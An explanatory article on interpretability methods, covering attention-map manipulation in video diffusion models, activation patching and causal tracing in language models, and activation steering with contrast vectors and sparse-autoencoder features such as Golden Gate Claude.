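Cole and Grierson infer that cross-attention sets the rough layout, which they call "content syntax", while the value vectors and the feed-forward layers probably determine how things look, including which way up they are.

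Their idea about cross-attention is plausible, but the flip is weak evidence for or against it. The map for "horse" marks where the horse is, and the prompt has no separate words for its head and hooves. Flipping the map moves the marked area to a mirrored height. An upright horse at that height would fit the flipped map, so it isn't surprising that no upside-down horse appeared, but this doesn't explain why the horse was broken up.

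The part about values and feed-forward layers is harder to accept. Each word has one value vector per block, which is the same for every patch, and the feed-forward network applies the same weights to every patch. Neither alone distinguishes the top of the frame from the bottom. If someone reversed the order of the rows in the starting noise and in every self-attention and cross-attention map, the transformer would do the same arithmetic with its rows reversed, and the sky patches would end up at the bottom. Feed-forward layers may well store what a hoof looks like, but the information that hooves belong below heads has to reach the patches through self-attention, where the position codes are.

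Experiments on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model also point to self-attention. When Wen and colleagues copied the self-attention maps from a video of a moving car into a run prompted with a running dog, the result kept the structure of the car video and did not follow the new prompt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Old Scene Lives in the Cache*, used a version of Wan that generates video in short blocks and draws on earlier frames through self-attention. They shifted the position codes of those earlier frames sideways without changing the frames' content. Shortly after the shift, the background in new frames had moved about 14 pixels for every patch of shift, close to the 16 pixels a patch covers, while the area around the main subject had moved only about 5. Cole and Grierson could have measured their own shifts in the same way.

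One possible explanation for the fragments is that the flipped cross-attention puts the prompt's content in one place, while self-attention, whose codes are not flipped, arranges the scene as if that content were somewhere else.

Repeated flipping could also have broken the horse up. The tool flips the map in all 30 blocks at each of the 10 steps, and the model computes each new map from patches that earlier flips have changed. If the horse is 3 patches above the middle of the frame, the flipped map puts it 3 patches below. If the horse moves there, the next map shows it below the middle, and the next flip moves it back up. It could settle only in the middle, with material from the top and bottom overlapping. That would explain a nose like a hoof, and also a published image in which an extreme horizontal flip produced two matching halves. It fits less well with the mirrored layouts that Cole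 and Grierson saw after other horizontal flips. A shift might have the same problem, since each new shift would start from a subject that had already moved.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by borrowing a method from Prompt-to-Prompt and running two generations side by side from the same seed. The first would run normally, and the second would replace its own attention maps with the first run's, some of them flipped. Each map would then be flipped at most once, so no flip could undo an earlier one.

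| Maps flipped in the second run | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention only | A whole horse would mean that repeated flipping caused the fragments. Fragments would mean that self-attention works against the flip. |
| Self-attention only | An upside-down layout would mean that self-attention can set the orientation without help. |
| Both | The layout should turn over. If it stayed upright, Cole and Grierson's explanation would look much better. |

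Even a successful flip would look odd, because the detail inside each patch would stay upright.

### Bending a video while it plays

Users of Cole and Grierson's first tool had to wait for each video. In June 2026, with Rebecca Fiebrink, they presented the real-time plugin. Its speed of about 15 frames per second depends on faster versions of Wan, including *LongLive* (2025). On an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card, LongLive generates 20.7 frames per second, compared with 0.78 for the original 1.3-billion-parameter model. LongLive needs only a few denoising steps for each short block of video, and it caches the keys and values of earlier frames instead of recomputing them.

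The new tool also reaches the rest of the block:

| Part of the block | What a user can change |
|---|---|
| Self-attention | Amplify or add noise to the maps, the values or the output |
| Cross-attention | The same, for chosen words if wanted, plus the shifts, rotations and other transformations of the first tool |
| Feed-forward network | Amplify, threshold or add noise to the hidden neurons; alter the input or output |

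Each block's feed-forward network has 8,960 hidden neurons, or 268,800 across the 30 blocks, and a user can select a single neuron. Each neuron has one activation per patch, so its activations form a map like those in StyleGAN2, with time as an extra dimension.

In one demonstration, Cole and colleagues used the prompt "a purple tulip flower" and varied the strength of "purple tulip" between 0 and 1. The flower changed colour and shape while the composition stayed the same. The sweep, in which single words had a weak effect, used a different kind of intervention. A shift or rotation moves a word's contribution elsewhere, while setting the strength to 0 removes it, here for two of the three words that describe the flower.

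They also added the same amount of noise to all the hidden neurons in the early, middle or late blocks. Early noise changed the coarse shapes, and late noise changed the fine detail. As with StyleGAN2's layers, an early change passes through far more of the network than a late one, so this difference doesn't necessarily show what each block does. Tripling different ranges of neurons within the first ten blocks also gave different pictures, and this is a better comparison because the depth stays the same. However, the published examples are a selection and, as with Broad's feature groups, include no random sets for comparison.

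Cole and colleagues plan to do this kind of mapping properly and to study working artists. For now, the evidence that live control gives artists a better feel for the model, or "material intimacy", is the makers' own experience.

### Frames that hold back a change

Moving a slider may have little visible effect, because every new patch draws on cached frames from before the change through self-attention. The tool has buttons to clear the cache or turn it off. Both make the sliders more responsive, but they shorten how long the video stays coherent.

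LongLive's developers had encountered the same problem with prompts and attributed it to traces of the old prompt in the cache, so they recomputed the stored keys and values from the same frames with the new prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that this isn't enough. They changed the prompt 23 seconds into each of 32 videos, for example from a city street to an aquarium tunnel, and checked 6.7 seconds later whether three objects from the old scene had gone. With LongLive's method, all 32 videos still contained at least one of them.

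LongLive permanently stores the first few frames of the video, which help it stay consistent, and a moving window of recent frames, about a second and a half long in this experiment. Zhou and colleagues replaced each kind with frames generated from the new prompt alone. In videos that showed people, they also measured how closely the face resembled the one before the change, on a scale where 1 is identical.

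| Stored frames after the change | Videos free of the old objects | Face similarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| All kept | 0 of 32 | 0.73 |
| First frames replaced | 3 of 32 | 0.40 |
| Recent frames replaced | 20 of 32 | 0.36 |
| Both replaced | 31 of 32 | 0.35 |
| Scene replaced, patches showing the subject kept | 30 of 32 | 0.59 |

After 6.7 seconds, new frames had filled the window more than four times. The old street remained because each block of video had copied it from the previous block. An artist who clears the whole cache can expect the video to respond quickly to the slider, but also to show a different person.

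The last row is Zhou and colleagues' own method. A bending tool might work better with something like it than with a reset button, though the few seconds of computation it adds at each change would be a nuisance for someone moving a slider continuously. The experiment changed prompts, not bending settings. A new prompt describes different objects, while a blur or an amplified neuron may only alter the texture, so the cache could weaken these two kinds of change to different degrees.

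## Activation patching: locating a fact inside a language model

A language model is a transformer, like Wan, and a user can scale or remove its activations in the same ways. Interpretability researchers also use activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. The resulting change in the output is evidence of what information the copied activations carry. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version called causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

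### The running sum

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Every layer then adds something to the list at each position. If h is the list at one position, layer l computes

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a is the output of the layer's attention heads, small operations that run in parallel and bring in information from the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward network's output, m, depends on only one position. Researchers usually call this network the MLP (multilayer perceptron) and the running sum the residual stream.

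After the last layer, the model rescales the sum at the final position and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If a number in the stream starts at 1 and three layers add 4, 0 and −4, the fourth layer reads 1 because the third layer cancelled what the first added.

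### Three runs of the model

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but one activation gets its clean value back. The later layers compute on from there.

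If P is the probability of the correct next token, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

For this prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, its indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43 percent of the total.

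Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed. Restoring late-layer states at the final token also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

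They then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs brought back up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. This result therefore implicates a range of layers rather than a single one. In another test, they restored a state but kept the later MLP outputs at that position corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs, which suggests that the MLPs in between are essential to the effect.

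Some individual cases differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and the model's answer about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters did not depend on "Electric". Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, because much weaker noise often left the model's answer unchanged, with little to restore.

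"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper tested this by editing the weights of one such MLP with a method called ROME, which uses the same kind of update as Bau's model rewriting for image generators. The update links a key to a new value. The key is the MLP's activation for "Space Needle", and an optimiser finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris". On a standard test of 10,000 facts, 99.8 percent of the edits produced the new answer. Fine-tuning one layer succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

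ROME needs a value from the middle of the MLP, but ordinary PyTorch hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of modules. graphpatch, a Python library whose demonstrations include ROME, uses PyTorch's compiler to extract the model's computational graph, so a user can record or replace any intermediate value without rewriting the model's code. Where the compiler fails, the library gives much the same access as hooks or NNsight. One of its examples sets Llama's logit for "Paris" to zero. Llama then continues "The Eiffel Tower, located in" with "the heart of the French capital", so blocking the word does not remove the fact.

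### Restoring or corrupting

Causal tracing copies clean values into a corrupted run. An experimenter can also copy corrupted values into a clean run, and the two methods can give different results. This can happen, for example, when heads A and B both carry a fact in the clean run and neither does in the corrupted run.

| How the answer depends on the heads | Copy A's clean value into the corrupted run | Copy A's corrupted value into the clean run |
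|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The right answer returns | The right answer stays |
| Both heads are needed | The answer stays wrong | The right answer disappears |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first kind of copying "denoising" and the second "noising". Denoising finds activations sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising finds those necessary to keep it. A large effect in causal tracing therefore means that a state was enough to bring back part of the answer, though the model might still answer correctly without that state.

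### What to put in place of a removed activation

To ablate a component, an experimenter has to choose a replacement for its output. Zero is the simplest choice, but a component may never output zero in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, treats zero ablation as inherently off-distribution. The component's average output is usually closer to normal. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) averages each head's output over 500 examples. But if a head outputs −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, its average is 0, which it may never output either.

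Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt. The model did compute that value, but the result depends on which prompt is used. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the results differed substantially between them.

The replacement can even change the sign of the result, because the model rescales the residual stream before computing its logits. Suppose the stream ends as the vector (4, 3), and the logit of the correct token is the first number divided by the vector's length. The length is 5, so the logit is 0.8. If one head contributed (1, 3), setting its contribution to zero leaves (3, 0), which has length 3. The logit rises to 1, even though the head had increased the first number.

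Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed this in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Setting a head in the last layer to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive. For another head, they measured the divisor on the 2 percent of tokens where the head contributed most. It shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75 percent under mean ablation and on 90.66 percent under resample ablation.

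### Removing connections instead of components

A component's output reaches every later component through the running sum, and ablation normally removes it for all of them. An experimenter can instead remove it from the input of just one later component. If the embedding is 1 and head A adds 2, heads B and C in a later layer both receive 3. Cutting the connection from A to B changes B's input to 1 and leaves C's at 3.

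Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, used such cuts to make GPT-2 Small write less toxic text. They described the model as a graph of 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output, with 11,611 connections. Each connection gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the receiving component reads

w·v + (1 − w)·μ

where v is the sender's real output and μ is its replacement, either zero or its average. Training adjusts only these weights. It tries to make the model worse at predicting toxic forum posts and keep it good at predicting ordinary web text, with as few cuts as possible. At the end, the method rounds each weight to 0 or 1. With zero as the replacement it cut 12 connections, and with the average it cut 84.

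The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from an automatic classifier. The last two columns give the model's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity after the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
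| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned for the same goal | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity, but the model then did badly on ordinary text whenever something toxic came before it. The cuts avoided that damage but left much of the toxicity. They were chosen by training to raise the model's loss on toxic text. That loss rose only from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 cuts and fell to 4.895 with 84, so the model could still predict toxic posts about as well as before. These results show only that the toxic behaviour partly depends on the cut connections, although Li and colleagues describe their method as finding connections that are necessary for a behaviour. Their main comparison also has no model with 12 random connections cut.

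### Tracing did not predict where editing works

ROME worked well in the layers where the average causal trace was strongest, which seemed to confirm causal tracing. Hase and colleagues checked whether this held for individual facts by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and editing each one at several layers. Many facts had their strongest trace outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits.

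Tracing a fact did little to show which layer to edit, because edits were not reliably more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

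Those figures are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they look, because ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success, 58.5 percent on average. Tracing could therefore have added far more, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the edit had to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, the task most like causal tracing.

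The running sum helps explain this result. Suppose three layers add 0, 5 and 0 to the score of "Seattle" over "Paris". Only the second layer holds the fact, but an edit that makes any of the three subtract another 10 will change the answer to "Paris". Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one of them doesn't show that the fact was there before. The tracing results may still be right about where information passes through the model, but that is a separate question from which layer to edit.

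### When part of an activation does more than the whole

An activation is a long list of numbers, and a fact might occupy only one direction in it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a direction. It adjusts the direction until copying only the part of the activation along it makes the model answer as if it had received the other prompt.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that this can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its own input:

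h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h2 + h3

The first unit has no influence on the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5, but only along the direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2. The patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each unit, so (h1, h2, h3) changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Copying only h3, which carries the input to the output, also gives 5.

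Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and its attention heads use the order of the two names to identify that name. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, with 100 percent meaning that none was left. The last column shows the result of patching without the part of the direction that later components cannot read.

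| Where they patched | Whole activation | Learned direction | Readable part only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inside the MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The direction in the residual stream passes this test, but the one in the MLP fails. Makelov and colleagues also showed that an edit like ROME's is nearly equivalent to changing one direction in an MLP. Such an edit could therefore activate an unused pathway in a layer that never held the fact, which would help explain what Hase and colleagues found.

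Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same test to h3, the direction in the small network that everyone agrees is genuine. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

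The calculation depends on leaving the readable part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line it spans, so they first rescale it to length 1. The hidden units then become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so h3 passes. But the misleading mixture of h1 and h2 also passes, because its readable part lies on the same line. With a single output, the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one. The MLP in GPT-2 Small has 768 outputs, so this particular problem doesn't arise there.

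Wu and colleagues have a better point about the size of the effect. The patch in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often supply the same information, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion", since Wu and colleagues consider such directions a normal part of how networks represent things.

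*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. One part can therefore exceed the total only if the rest has the opposite effect. In Makelov's MLP, copying a learned direction had an effect of 46.7 percent and copying the whole activation had an effect of −8 percent, which implies an effect of about −55 percent for the rest. DAS tends to select such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect.

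Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying the whole activation at 18,221 places in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one test, they switched the wording of a movie review from positive to negative or the other way round. Averaged over both kinds of switch, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9 percent of the effect of switching the review, while copying only the component along the direction DAS learned produced 86 percent. Much of the extra effect came from changes in how strongly later positions attended to the patched one. Most of it disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole activation.

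Makelov's practical warning therefore holds even for someone who rejects the word "illusion". A learned direction with a strong effect may be mostly a product of its training. Copying the whole activation is a check that takes only a few runs and no training. On CausalGym, a public benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as this copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that nearly all of that lead was excess produced by training.

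### Later layers can make up for a loss

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt later layers.

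In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more. Late MLPs, which usually lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. For layers around the middle of the network, these responses made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit, so a layer that contributed 1.0 might seem to contribute only 0.3. They named this the Hydra effect. Other researchers had suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

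Rushing and Nanda found the same kind of compensation when they removed single attention heads from several families of models, using ordinary text instead of prompts about facts. The compensation was incomplete and irregular. For some tokens it more than made up for the missing head, so the model did better without it. Perhaps 30 percent of the compensation came from rescaling the residual stream, as in the (4, 3) example, without any other component taking over.

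Part of what looks like repair may be ordinary operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) first compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one has just written. When the researchers then changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

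Suppose a layer adds 5 to a logit and the next layer responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the first layer removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 3. An experimenter who expected a drop of 5 would mistake the difference for compensation, although no other layer had taken over the first layer's role. Here the direct effect of 5 overstates the layer's contribution, and the total effect of 3 is the better measure. When another component does compensate, as layer 20 seemed to, the total effect understates what the ablated layer contributed before. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to examine what the later layers did after the ablation. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern of correction in GPT-2, so it probably doesn't affect Meng's main results.

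### Testing a whole circuit

Much recent work looks for circuits, sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. To test a circuit, an experimenter leaves it alone and patches everything outside it with values from a corrupted prompt. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) does this for models that take in both sound and text. The usual score is

faithfulness = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

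where m measures the behaviour, for instance the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. If m is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3.25 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 4.25/5, or 85 percent. That is the threshold in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the smallest sufficient circuits in versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

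Finding the circuit is harder than testing it. Even GPT-2 Small would require 11,611 patches for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once by multiplying the change in each value by the gradient, the rate at which m responds to a small change. The estimate fails where the response isn't a straight line. If a unit computes ReLU(a − 1) and a patch raises a from 0 to 3, the unit's output rises by 2. But the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. At a = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the gradients are 0, 1 and 1, and their average times 3 is 2, the correct answer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes another correction, which uses a few exact patches.

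A circuit can also fit one set of prompts and fail on similar ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits containing 5 percent of GPT-2's connections on the task with Mary and John. With plain attribution patching, a circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on a variant with filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, so the method had not found the best circuit of this size even for the prompts it was run on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

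Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace learned features instead of heads and neurons. Small networks called transcoders replace the MLPs and reproduce their outputs from a few active features. For one prompt, the graph shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Some transcoders let one feature write to several layers. Patrawala and colleagues see a theoretical advantage in this, because such a feature can include both what one layer writes and what the next removes.

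The graph describes the stand-in, so researchers still have to change the features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements suggest how much this can matter. When they froze all later attention weights in their six small models, copying whole activations kept 90 percent of its summed effect, but the directions learned by DAS kept only 61 percent of theirs.

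## Activation steering: adding a concept to a language model's computation

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by subtracting one run's activations from another's and adding the difference to a third run. Patching, by contrast, copies activations from one run to another. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced a version of steering that needs only two short prompts and no training.

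### The wedding vector

Their main example makes GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model from the fact-tracing experiments, write about weddings:

1. Run the model on the word "weddings" and save the residual stream where it enters a chosen layer.
2. Do the same with a blank space in place of the word.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt. At the same layer, add the steering vector times a coefficient c, and let the later layers continue from there.

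If h is the residual stream for the user's prompt, and h₊ and h₋ are the saved activations, the chosen layer now reads

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, with values (6, 5) for "weddings" and (6, 1) for the space. The steering vector is then their difference, (0, 4). With c = 1, adding it changes a prompt's (7, −1) to (7, 3).

To find the best layer, Turner and colleagues used the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and generated 200 continuations for each layer, with c = 1. The vector already worked at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where more than 90 percent of the continuations contained a word like "bride" or "marry", compared with about 2 percent without steering. Because "weddings" is a single token, the vector directly changes the activations at only one word of the prompt, "I", and attention carries the effect from there to the later words.

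The choice of which prompt to subtract can determine whether the method works. Given "I hate you because", the model continued with insults when steered with "Love" minus a space, but with a declaration of love when steered with "Love" minus "Hate". Presumably, subtracting "Hate" removes what the two words have in common and leaves their differences.

A simpler alternative to steering is to type "weddings" in front of the text. Turner and colleagues compared the two methods by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On documents that mention weddings, steering lowered perplexity by 12.5 percent and the typed word lowered it by 11 percent. On other documents, steering made almost no difference, while the typed word raised perplexity by 13 percent. The vector's effect therefore differs from that of the extra word, but a single stray word is about the weakest prompt they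 could have compared it with.

The vector made "bride" about five times as likely on average. It also more than doubled the probability of "OG" and "08", which have no obvious connection with weddings. Other vectors failed. One meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a scream produced gibberish. When the researchers repeated their examples on the larger Llama-13B, the vectors for anger and for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome stopped working.

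In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues made the method less dependent on the choice of a single pair of prompts by averaging the difference in activations over many pairs of examples. They add this average at every position after the user's prompt.

### When the coefficient is too large

GPT-2's layers rescale the residual stream before they read it, so what counts is the size of the steering vector relative to everything else in the stream. Here is the two-number example again, rescaled to length 1:

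| Coefficient | Stream after the addition | What the layer reads |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | (7, −1) | (0.99, −0.14) |
| 1 | (7, 3) | (0.92, 0.39) |
| 10 | (7, 39) | (0.18, 0.98) |
| 100 | (7, 399) | (0.02, 1.00) |

At 10, the vector leaves almost none of the prompt's influence at that position, so going from 10 to 100 changes little.

Turner and colleagues typically used coefficients between 3 and 15, which change the stream drastically. The vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" is about as large as the stream itself, so at the coefficient of 10 they used, it made up roughly 90 percent of the stream at the positions where they added it. A random vector of the same size as the unmultiplied anger vector had little visible effect on the text, so the vector's direction matters, not only its size.

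A large coefficient can make the text incoherent. Adding the vector for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" at layer 20 with a coefficient of 4 produced fluent sentences about weddings. With a coefficient of 100, the model wrote "I don't know what i n the being of it". But the anger vector produced readable text even with a coefficient of 2,000, and the researchers could not explain why.

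One likely reason is that the vectors cover different amounts of the prompt. "Anger" and "Calm" are two tokens each, and the prompt in that test was three sentences long, so nearly all of it stayed intact. The wedding sentences are longer and differ at six of the eight word positions in the prompt about the friend, so at 100 the model had almost no prompt left to continue. Adding the anger vector at six positions of a short prompt would test this explanation.

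Steered text can also stay grammatical but drift off topic. *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* gives an example that used a vector combining several wedding prompts. After an opening sentence about science as an antidote to superstition, the model generated a statement that it was an expert on weddings.

### Sparse autoencoders

Activation addition requires the user to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder goes through a model's activations and learns a long list of directions, called features, without anyone naming them first. It is a small network with two layers. The first computes how active each feature is, and the second tries to rebuild the original activation from the active features:

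fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the model's activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, fᵢ is the activity of feature i, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts eᵢ, aᵢ, dᵢ and b to make the following sum small:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes activity. Suppose x is (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activities of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. It could also rebuild it exactly from the single direction (0.6, 0.8), with an activity of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. The penalty therefore favours using a few features that fit well over many that each fit a little.

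Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the features accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

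### Golden Gate Claude

One of the 34 million features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues labelled features by reading the texts that activated them most, and almost all of the top texts for this feature mentioned the bridge. Other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions activated it more weakly. The researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted the label. The feature also responded to the bridge's name in Japanese, Greek and Russian, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. According to Anthropic, nearby features included ones for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*.

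To test what the feature does, the researchers clamped it, which means fixing its activity at one value for every token. In terms of the equations above, clamping feature i at v changes the stream to

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

A reader's summary of *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet* gives the clamped value, v, as ten times the feature's maximum in the training data. If the maximum were 8, v would be 80. A word that already activated the feature at 8 would get another 72, and a word that didn't activate it, such as one about cooking, would get the full 80. Clamping therefore brings the feature to the same level on every word, unlike Turner's method, which adds the same amount whatever the text is about.

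When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model said that it was an AI and had none. With the feature clamped, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

In May 2024 Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. The company's *Golden Gate Claude* describes some typical answers. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison reports in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

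The demonstration gave the public a rare chance to talk to a commercial model with altered activations, though visitors could not choose the feature or its strength. It showed that a direction learned without labels could control what a large model wrote, and that the model could still answer in whole sentences. This is better evidence of what a feature does than a label based only on observing its activations. In GAN Dissection, for example, one unit predicted large windows well, but the network did not need it to draw them.

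Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum did not show what the feature does at ordinary levels. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own rating system judged the median text that activates the feature irrelevant to the bridge. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". This is a good objection if the label is meant as an explanation. Ten times the maximum is far outside the range the later layers received in training, whereas GAN Dissection set units to the average value they had where the object was present. Clamping the feature at several values between zero and its normal maximum would reveal more about its everyday role.

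The demonstration also could not show that steering was better than a prompt. Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to pretend to be a bridge, and the mechanism is different. But a visitor could not have seen this from the answers, since a chatbot with the right instructions will also claim to be a bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published in October 2024, describes the earlier tests as qualitative.

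### Compared with simply asking

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison on two open models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features and tried to introduce each one into the models' answers to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

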